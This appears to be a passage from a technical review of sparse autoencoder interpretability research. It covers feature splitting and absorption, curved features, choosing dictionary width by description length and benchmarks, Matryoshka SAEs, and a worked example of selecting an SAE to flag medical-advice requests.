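For α = 2, an SAE with 131,072 latents is guaranteed to recover about 362 features, up to the constant. The guarantee is very weak when α is close to 1, which may be the realistic case. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes the concept frequencies that Templeton and colleagues studied as roughly Zipfian, which corresponds to α near 1.

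Peng and colleagues say their bound is not tight, partly because it applies to any dictionary with a low enough error, not just the best one. They trained SAEs on artificial data with 4,096 known features, of which eight were active at a time. The features' sampling weights followed a power law with an exponent of 1.6. At widths from 128 to 2,048, an average of 94–96% of latents had a match with similar activity in every wider SAE. The theorem explains why common features might persist, but it greatly underestimates how many do.

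### Parents and children under two objectives

The recovery principle excludes hierarchies, because "labrador" is never active without "dog". Peng and colleagues handle these in a separate theorem about families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If the family is common enough, the dictionary has one latent that is active with the parent and one for each child. The theorem doesn't determine the children's directions. For any positive number t, with p and c as the directions of parent and child and x and y as their strengths,

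xp + yc = (x + ty)p + y(c − tp)

An SAE can therefore subtract some of the parent's direction from the child latent and compensate by activating the parent latent more strongly, without changing when either latent is active.

Absorption is the reverse trade. The child latent takes over some of the parent latent's activity, so the parent latent's activity has to fall by the same amount. The reconstruction stays exact only if the parent is always strong enough to allow this. Peng and colleagues assume that a child can be much stronger than its parent, in which case the parent latent would sometimes need a negative activity. In the simple example of "starts with S" and "short", both features always had a strength of 1, so nothing prevented absorption. With a cap on s, whether a parent survives can therefore depend on how the strengths of real features vary.

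With a penalty on total activity, parents can be absorbed even when the strengths vary freely. A little absorption lowers the total activity and causes errors only on the few inputs where the parent is very weak. These errors are much smaller than the reduction in the penalty. This agrees with Dorrell's result on nested latents. For the same features, a hard cap at the correct s can thus preserve a parent that a penalty on total activity would not. The two results differ because the objectives differ, and neither is evidence about whether the network represents hierarchies.

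The theories do conflict as forecasts for SAEs in general. Dorrell expects wider dictionaries to keep splitting concepts. Peng and colleagues expect the splits to reverse once the dictionary is wide enough and s is suitable. They predict that the penalty in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs was too strong, and that the many similar latents for places in San Francisco are mixtures that share a feature for the area. Training SAEs on the same activations at many widths, some with a penalty and others with a cap, would show whether the objective accounts for the difference.

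Dorrell found no nested latents in the GPT-2 SAE, while Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent and child pairs in their widest SAE. These counts don't contradict each other, because Dorrell counted only strict nesting, whereas Peng and colleagues required the parent to be active on at least about 70% of the child's inputs. A parent that absorption had switched off on a quarter of those inputs could still qualify.

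### Do latents persist as the dictionary grows?

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, with 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions respectively. For each model, they trained SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on about 90 million vectors. Each SAE had a hard cap on s, and the cap rose from 32 at the smallest widths to 128 at the largest.

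If the recovery principle holds, many latents in a small SAE should have a match in every larger one. Peng and colleagues paired latents one to one and counted a pair as a match if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of the latents in the SAEs of width 4,096, 72.6% for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger SAEs.

A compound of two equal parts would narrowly pass this threshold as a match for either part, so a "dog" latent could appear to persist when "dog in water" had replaced it. Comparing the latents' activity instead of their directions gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron, so false matches of this kind probably explain less than half of the result.

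Latents can also change even when width stays the same. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features when only the random seed differs. The seed sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. Peng and colleagues retrained three of their Gemini SAEs with new seeds and found that the features differed again, especially at larger widths.

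| Width | Latents matched after retraining at the same width | Latents matched in every larger SAE | Number matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 303 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 2,974 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 15,881 |

At a width of 512, nearly all latents reappeared with a new seed but only 59% appeared in every wider dictionary, so width caused most of the changes. At 32,768, almost half disappeared with a new seed alone, so most of the instability at that width can't be attributed to splitting. The SAE may have room for only some of the network's many rare features, with chance determining which ones it learns.

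The frequencies of the latents fit this explanation. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80–92% of the time, though the relationship was weaker in the smallest SAEs. Larger SAEs also had a similar number of common latents but many more rare ones, whereas k-means clusters all became smaller. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the width and the cap on s partly determine these patterns.

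The number of persistent latents kept rising with width, so the experiment does not show that the SAEs exhausted a fixed set of features, and it does not give an estimate of M. The test for persistence is also easier to pass at larger widths, since a latent in the SAE with 32,768 latents needs a match in only two larger SAEs, while one in the smallest SAE needs a match in eight.

Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different selections of the data, including one of Wikipedia-based datasets and one that excluded them. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in an SAE trained on another selection. For PCA, the figure was at most 15% and usually about 1%. PCA is a weak baseline, because its directions can rotate freely when several of them explain similar amounts of variation. Retraining an SAE of the same width on the same data would be a better comparison,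 because it would show how many of the mismatches come from the change of data.

Matches between the two models were less common. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the widest Gemini SAE (8%) had a Nemotron match with an activity correlation of at least 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the number to 27,000 (21%). This suggests that a feature count for one model would not automatically apply to another. Each model could still have a fixed set of features, since the two sets may well differ.

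All of these results come from embeddings of whole texts, while most of the SAEs discussed earlier describe the activations of single tokens inside a network. Peng and colleagues name single-token activations as a natural next test.

### Do lost parents return?

The theory also predicts that a parent concept lost to splitting will reappear in a large enough SAE. Peng and colleagues tested this on three hierarchies with known labels: the first one and two letters of words, the continents and countries of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the best single latent on one part of the data and calculated its F1 score on another. The average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 for every level of all three hierarchies.

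The loss and return are clearest for words starting with A. For each of four groups of words, the table gives the share that the best "starts with A" latent detected.

| Width | s | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents detected 78–89% of the words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as", and each of those latents contained some of the "starts with A" direction. In the widest SAE, the general latent was again active across all four groups, and each group also had its own latent that detected 75–87% of the group's words.

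However, s rose along with the width. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same s of 128 as the widest ones, the general concept no longer disappeared at intermediate widths. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from setting s too low. The concept's reappearance is good evidence that a parent and its children can coexist in one dictionary, but not that width alone brings the parent back. Testing that would require keeping s at 32 in the widest SAEs as well.

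They explain the loss with an example of pets. An SAE with one latent for pets, cats and dogs mixes "pet" with some "cat" and "dog". With two latents, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent is active for all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately. But if each feature always has the same strength, two latents are enough to reconstruct both animals exactly, with one latent active for each animal. A third latent becomes useful only if the strengths vary, for example if some inputs are strongly about pets but only weakly about cats.

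Peng and colleagues looked for such mixtures in real SAEs by expressing the directions in smaller SAEs as sums of directions from the widest Gemini SAE. A latent for "transform" in the SAE with 4,096 latents combined the word itself with the Transformers films, electrical transformers and mathematical transformations. This analysis uses the widest SAE's latents as a stand-in for the true features, so it can't show whether those latents are mixtures too.

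### Curved features

Michaud and colleagues study features whose values form a curved line or surface, called a manifold, such as the circle of weekdays. They trained SAEs on points around a circle, with a penalty on total activity. The loss kept falling as more latents covered the circle, each active on a shorter arc, until there were dozens of them. This resembles Dorrell's limit, because every point on a circle lies on a different ray from the centre.

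Latents that an SAE uses for a common curved feature are not available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues model this as dividing m latents among the features. If feature i is active with probability pᵢ, and its average loss when active is L(nᵢ) with nᵢ latents, the total loss is the sum of pᵢ × L(nᵢ). Features with a single direction need only one latent each, so the SAE learns the m most common ones, which is the same order as in the recovery principle.

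For curved features, they assume that L(n) = n^(−β). A small β means that the loss falls slowly, so adding latents to the same feature remains worthwhile for longer. They also assume that pᵢ is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), which makes their α one less than the exponent in Peng and colleagues' power law. The best division of the latents then follows in four steps:

1. At the best division, moving a latent from one feature to another brings no gain. The value of pᵢ × nᵢ^(−(1+β)) must therefore be the same for every feature that has latents.
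2. This makes nᵢ proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)).
3. If β is less than α, this falls so quickly that the most common features take a fixed share of the latents, however wide the SAE is. The number of features found grows only as m^((1+β)/(1+α)).
4. If β is greater than α, the share taken by any one feature shrinks towards zero, and the number of features found grows in proportion to m.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for instance, an SAE that is 16 times as wide finds only eight times as many features. A single curved feature can be enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues ran a numerical simulation with α = 0.5 in which only the most common feature was curved. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used about 97 million latents on the curved one.

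The scaling laws for reconstruction error are not enough to determine which case applies, because the loss falls as a power law in both. The exponent is the smaller of α and β.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have this problem, because α depends on the true frequencies of a network's features and β on their shapes, and nobody knows either. Their model also assumes that different features occupy perpendicular spaces and that each latent is used for only one feature, which rules out absorption. Peng and colleagues suggest that curves could instead come from ordinary features whose activations are correlated, and found small sets of latents that reproduce the shapes formed by dates and colours.

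One of Michaud and colleagues' own experiments suggests that the problem may be limited in practice. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as direction, the SAEs did not cover the shape with ever more latents, and the loss stopped falling early. A likely reason is that a latent activates when a weighted sum passes a fixed threshold. A threshold that selects a short arc at one distance misses points closer to the centre and selects a much longer arc further out. Dorrell's ideal dictionary has no encoder, so it would still give every direction its own latent, because points in the same direction lie on the same ray whatever their distance. If real curved features vary in strength like this, the encoder may stop an SAE from dividing them indefinitely, even though doing so would improve the objective.

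## How can a number be chosen, or the choice avoided, in practice?

Nobody has measured M for a real layer, so anyone who needs a dictionary has to choose its size, m, on other grounds. They can pick the dictionary that describes the activations in the fewest bits, or try several sizes on the task at hand. They can also train a large dictionary and keep only the latents that matter for one question, or train a dictionary that works at several sizes. All of these approaches still need other settings, such as an error tolerance, and the result can depend heavily on them.

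### Counting bits

Minimum description length is a statistical principle that favors the model that can transmit the data in the fewest bits. In a May 2023 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers suggested applying it to dictionaries. A larger dictionary takes more bits to write down but can allow sparser descriptions of the activations, which take fewer bits, so the total might be lowest at some intermediate size.

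Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, developed the idea for SAEs. To transmit an activation, a sender names the active latents and gives the strength of each. This takes at most about

bits per activation = s × (B + log₂ m)

where B is the number of bits for each strength and log₂ m is the number needed to pick one latent out of m. Their example is an SAE for GPT-2 Small with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on a typical token. With B = 7, each active latent costs 7 + 14.6 = 21.6 bits, and the whole activation costs 1,405. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly would take 5,376 bits, although that would lose less information, since the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

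Doubling m adds one bit for every active latent, while removing an active latent saves all of its bits. The table, calculated from the formula, shows how far s must fall to offset the bits added by a wider dictionary at the same error.

| Width (m) | Bits per active latent | Largest s that stays within 1,405 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 21.6 | 65 |
| 50,000 | 22.6 | 62 |
| 1 million | 26.9 | 52 |
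| 34 million | 32.0 | 43 |

To choose an SAE, Ayonrinde and colleagues replace this upper bound with a more exact count:

1. Set the largest acceptable error.
2. Train SAEs with different values of m and s that all meet this limit.
3. Round the latents' strengths as coarsely as the limit allows.
4. Calculate the entropy of each latent's rounded values, which is the average number of bits an ideal code would need for them, and add up the results. A latent that is almost always zero costs very little.
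5. Keep the SAE with the lowest total.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with SAEs that rebuilt the images themselves rather than a network's activations. All the SAEs had about the same error on test images. The narrow ones with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, while the wide ones with few active latents learned something close to whole digits. The total was lowest in between, where the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. They describe the chosen SAE by these strokes and show its size only on a plot.

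The chosen size depends on the error limit, because the method does not convert the remaining error into bits. A commenter on the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* asked whether one SAE might be better with few bits and another with more. An author expected this but had not tested it rigorously. If so, two researchers with different error limits could correctly choose different sizes for the same layer.

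The method also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, because the sender transmits it only once. At 8 bits per number, the GPT-2 dictionary would take about 150 million bits, or only 0.15 bits per activation for a billion activations. But the omission matters a lot for extremely wide dictionaries. If each of a billion training activations had its own latent, the formula would give 7 + 30 = 37 bits per activation, far below 1,405. Counting the dictionary would add about 6,100 bits per latent and rule this option out. Measuring the error on new data would probably rule it out too, since memorised activations would rarely match new ones closely.

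Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a different extreme, a latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, and give its description length as 13,993 bits. An author explained in the forum comments that they had multiplied the bits for choosing the latent by 7, but their formula adds the 7, which gives 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE still needs fewer bits, but the difference is much smaller.

### Does counting bits prevent splitting?

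Minimizing s always favours a separate latent for blue squares, whereas counting bits favours one only if blue squares are common enough. Suppose "blue" and "square" are each present on 10% of inputs, always at the same strength. The dictionary can have a latent for each, or three latents that are never active together, for blue things that aren't square, squares that aren't blue, and blue squares. The bits in this table are sums of the latents' entropies.

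| Share of inputs with blue squares | Dictionary | Average s | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | two latents | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% | three latents | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 5% | two latents | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 5% | three latents | 0.15 | 0.86 |

At 1%, the two properties are independent and the simpler dictionary needs slightly fewer bits. At 5%, they occur together often enough that adding the third latent saves bits.

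Hierarchical concepts are harder to handle. If 10% of inputs contain an animal and half of those animals are birds, latents for "animal" and "bird" take 0.76 bits, while latents for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.57. Counting bits therefore favors the second pair, which, like absorption, leaves no latent that fires on all animals. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a tree-shaped dictionary in which the sender transmits the value of "bird" only when "animal" is active. This keeps the full "animal" latent and always takes fewer bits than splitting it into "bird" and "other animal", but in this example it saves less than 0.01 bits.

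### Later work on description length

Researchers can also use description length to decide what counts as one concept. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single latents with blocks, small groups of directions that switch on and off together. A block can represent a circle or curved surface that an ordinary SAE would cover with many latents. In a test with known curved features, blocks recovered 93–97% of the variation in each feature, compared with about 53% for the best-matching part of an ordinary SAE. On DINOv3, an image model, blocks needed fewer bits than an SAE at every width tested.

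The concepts Fel, Jacobs and colleagues found typically had two to four dimensions, so counting the blocks in a dictionary would give a smaller number than counting its directions. They used description length to choose the number of directions per block, because reconstruction error alone favours large blocks.

Training separate SAEs for many combinations of m and s is expensive. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) avoids part of this cost by letting training decide how many dictionary entries to use. Its loss has three parts:

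squared error + λ × total activity + sum of each entry's highest activity

The last part penalizes each entry's largest activity over the whole dataset, so an entry's penalty is zero only if the entry is never active. An earlier paper on this kind of penalty, *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025), found that the penalty concentrated activity on fewer entries on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. The researcher can then start with a large m and count the entries that remain in use, but that count depends on how heavily the loss weights the penalties relative to the error.

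### Choosing by how well an explanation works

CRAFT's tests with people measured whether an explanation helps someone predict a classifier's decisions, but only at m = 25. *ConSim* replaced the people with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which made varying m affordable. It covered 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, method and other settings for about $7.

The classifiers sorted short texts, for example by profession or by the sentiment of a film review. The language model first read a description of the task, which could include the concepts that mattered most for each class. It then saw example texts with the classifier's decisions and, in some versions, the concepts behind each decision. Finally, it predicted the classifier's decisions on new texts without explanations, and the score was the share it predicted correctly. NMF was the best extraction method overall.

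Some settings were repeated with seven different numbers of concepts, and the largest dictionaries had 500. The prompt included only concepts with a normalized importance above 0.05, so the language model never received all 500. A larger dictionary therefore adds little to the prompt, and the test barely penalizes it. If a person had to inspect the entire dictionary, for example to check a classifier for bias, 500 concepts could be far too many. Researchers who use this test should report both the dictionary size and the number of concepts included in the prompt.

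Scores are comparable only between explanations tested in the same setting, so the best number of concepts for film reviews may not be the best for professions. The best number may also differ between people and language models. *ConSim* treats its results as an approximation that can motivate studies with people.

### Does one width do best on every task?

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight tests. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with s from 20 to 1,000, and were trained on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. The table shows how the results changed as the width grew. The Matryoshka SAE often behaved differently from the other six designs.

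| Test | What it measures | Most designs | Matryoshka SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the network predicts text from the rebuilt activations | better | better |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts when it is active | better | better |
| Absorption | How often other latents take over part of a first-letter latent's job | worse | slightly worse |
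| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier | worse | generally better |

The last test used a classifier that should identify professions but had also learned to rely on gender. Karvonen and colleagues removed the 20 latents most relevant to gender and checked whether the classifier got better at identifying professions. Scores fell as dictionaries got wider, and this also happened when they removed other numbers of latents, so the decline is probably not just because 20 latents are a smaller share of a wide dictionary. They suspect that splitting spreads each concept over too many latents.

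No width was best on every test. The wider SAEs are better for accurate reconstruction and for latents that are easy to describe, while the narrower ones are usually better for removing a concept with a few latents. Training may explain part of the difference. All the SAEs were trained on the same number of tokens, so at equal s, the average latent in the widest SAEs was active on only a sixteenth as many tokens as in the narrowest.

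The best s also varied. Lower values often made latents easier to interpret, while higher values improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. On two tests of how cleanly an SAE separates concepts, an s above 400 worked best. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. They advise against combining the eight scores into one because any weighting would be arbitrary.

A good score is also weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's features. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Including such an SAE as a baseline shows how much of a score comes from training.

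### Keeping only the latents that matter for one question

A researcher who cares about only one concept can train a large dictionary first and decide afterwards how many of its latents to use. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, did this for the image generator SDXL-Turbo, to find a few latents that could add an object, such as a horse, to a picture or remove it.

Baker generates pictures of the object and marks which parts of each picture contain it. The method ranks the latents by how much more of the total activity they account for on the object than on other objects. It then trains linear probes to tell the object from its surroundings using only the top k latents, and chooses

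k = the fewest latents whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe that uses all latents

The search stops at 64 latents even if they miss the target, which is 95% of the full probe's accuracy. This target can be too easy to reach for small objects. If a bird covers 10% of the picture, a probe that never detects it is right 90% of the time. If the full probe is right 94% of the time, the target is 89.3%, so a probe using a single useless latent would pass. A measure such as the F1 score would avoid this problem.

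Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, asked which latents carry information about whether a film review is positive. With thousands of latents, some will seem related to sentiment by chance. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of an SAE's 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-70M, and limited false discoveries as follows:

1. Create a fake copy of each latent, called a knockoff. The copies imitate the correlations among the real latents but contain no additional information about sentiment.
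2. Train a classifier on the real latents and their copies together, using 4,096 sentences from reviews.
3. Subtract the size of each copy's weight from the size of the real latent's weight. An irrelevant latent is equally likely to get a positive or a negative result.
4. Use the number of strongly negative results to estimate how many strongly positive ones arose by chance. Set the threshold so that this estimate is at most 10% of the latents kept.

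This kept 129 latents. The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 13 of these 129 could be false. The limit also depends on the copies being realistic, but Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which doesn't reproduce latents that are often exactly zero.

The test doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the 512 latents carry no relevant signal. A latent can miss the threshold for lack of data or because a similar latent already supplies the same information, and splitting produces many similar latents. Some of the 32,256 latents left out at the start could also be relevant to sentiment.

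Baker looks for the smallest set that is good enough, while Enkhbayar tries to keep every latent that adds information. The two methods could return very different numbers for the same SAE and concept without either being wrong. Neither number is a count of the layer's features, and both would change if the researcher asked about another concept.

### One dictionary with several sizes

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, contain several dictionaries inside one another. The researcher chooses sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m. The smallest dictionary consists of the first m₁ latents, the next one of the first m₂, and so on. Each has to rebuild the activation a without help from the latents outside it:

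loss = |a − â(m₁)|² + |a − â(m₂)|² + … + |a − â(m)|²

Here â(m₁) is the reconstruction from the first m₁ latents. SAEs of this kind also limit the number of active latents and may use an extra term to revive dead ones. The earliest latents contribute to every reconstruction term, so they tend to represent common, general concepts, while later ones can add detail.

The word "short" shows how this discourages absorption. As before, its activation is p + c, the sum of the parent and child directions. Suppose the small dictionary has only the parent latent and the full dictionary has both. If the parent latent is active, the small dictionary misses only c, for an error of 1. If the child latent has absorbed p and the parent latent is inactive, the small dictionary misses both p and c, for an error of 2. The full dictionary has no error in either case, so absorption doubles the total error on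 this word.

Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of their eight tests, including absorption, when s was between about 40 and 200. They attribute the improvement with width to reduced splitting, since the smaller dictionaries retain the general concepts. The advantage often disappeared at higher s. On the smaller Pythia model, Matryoshka SAEs were no better at removing unwanted cues.

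Matryoshka SAEs usually have somewhat worse reconstruction, because latents that must work in a small dictionary can't specialise as much. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test on artificial data with known features, they matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a Matryoshka SAE on Pythia-160M with s at about 32 explained 90% of the variance, the same as an ordinary SAE with a hard cap, but its latents were less consistent between training runs (0.67 against 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match). The small dictionaries also remain prone to hedging.

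This design avoids choosing a single level of detail, but the researcher has to set several sizes instead of one. These sizes affect whether the loss discourages absorption. If "starts with S" and "short" are both among the first m₁ latents, every dictionary contains both, and the loss no longer discourages absorption. The researcher must also choose the total width m and the sparsity s.

### A worked example

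Suppose a team wants to flag messages in which someone asks a chatbot for medical advice, and a reviewer has to be able to see why the system flagged each message. The layer has 2,304 dimensions. The team could choose m and s as follows:

1. **Set the requirement before training any SAEs.** The reviewer can check at most 20 latents. Together, these should reach at least 95% of the F1 score of a probe trained on the layer's activations.
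2. **Label the messages.** Record the kind of question too, such as drug doses, injuries or children's fevers. Keep separate sets of messages for finding latents, for comparing SAEs and for the final test.
3. **Train the probe.** If its F1 score is too low, choose another layer. If the reviewer turns out not to need explanations, use the probe and stop here. Karvonen and colleagues note that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks.
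4. **Train twelve SAEs.** Use widths of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536, which are expansion factors of about 2, 7 and 28. At each width, set s to 25, 50, 100 and 200. Train them all on the same activations, and check whether the widest ones are still improving at the end.
5. **Find the fewest latents that meet the requirement in each SAE.** Rank the latents on the first set of messages and compare the SAEs on the second.
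6. **Count the missed messages by kind.** If the latents find 97% of all medical questions but only 40% of those about children's fevers, look for a narrower latent that has absorbed them. Add it to the set, or train a Matryoshka SAE of the same width and see whether the gap closes.
7. **Retrain the best few SAEs with new random seeds.** Treat differences smaller than the variation between seeds as ties, and take the smallest m among the tied SAEs. If the best width or s is at the edge of the range, extend the range and repeat.
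8. **Test the chosen SAE once on the remaining messages.**

The team should report m, s, the number of latents in use, the training text, the requirement and the results for all twelve SAEs. It could then say, for example, that 9 of 16,384 latents were enough to meet its requirement on these messages. This result would not show that the layer has nine features for medical advice, because lowering the requirement from 95% to 90% might have left only four latents.
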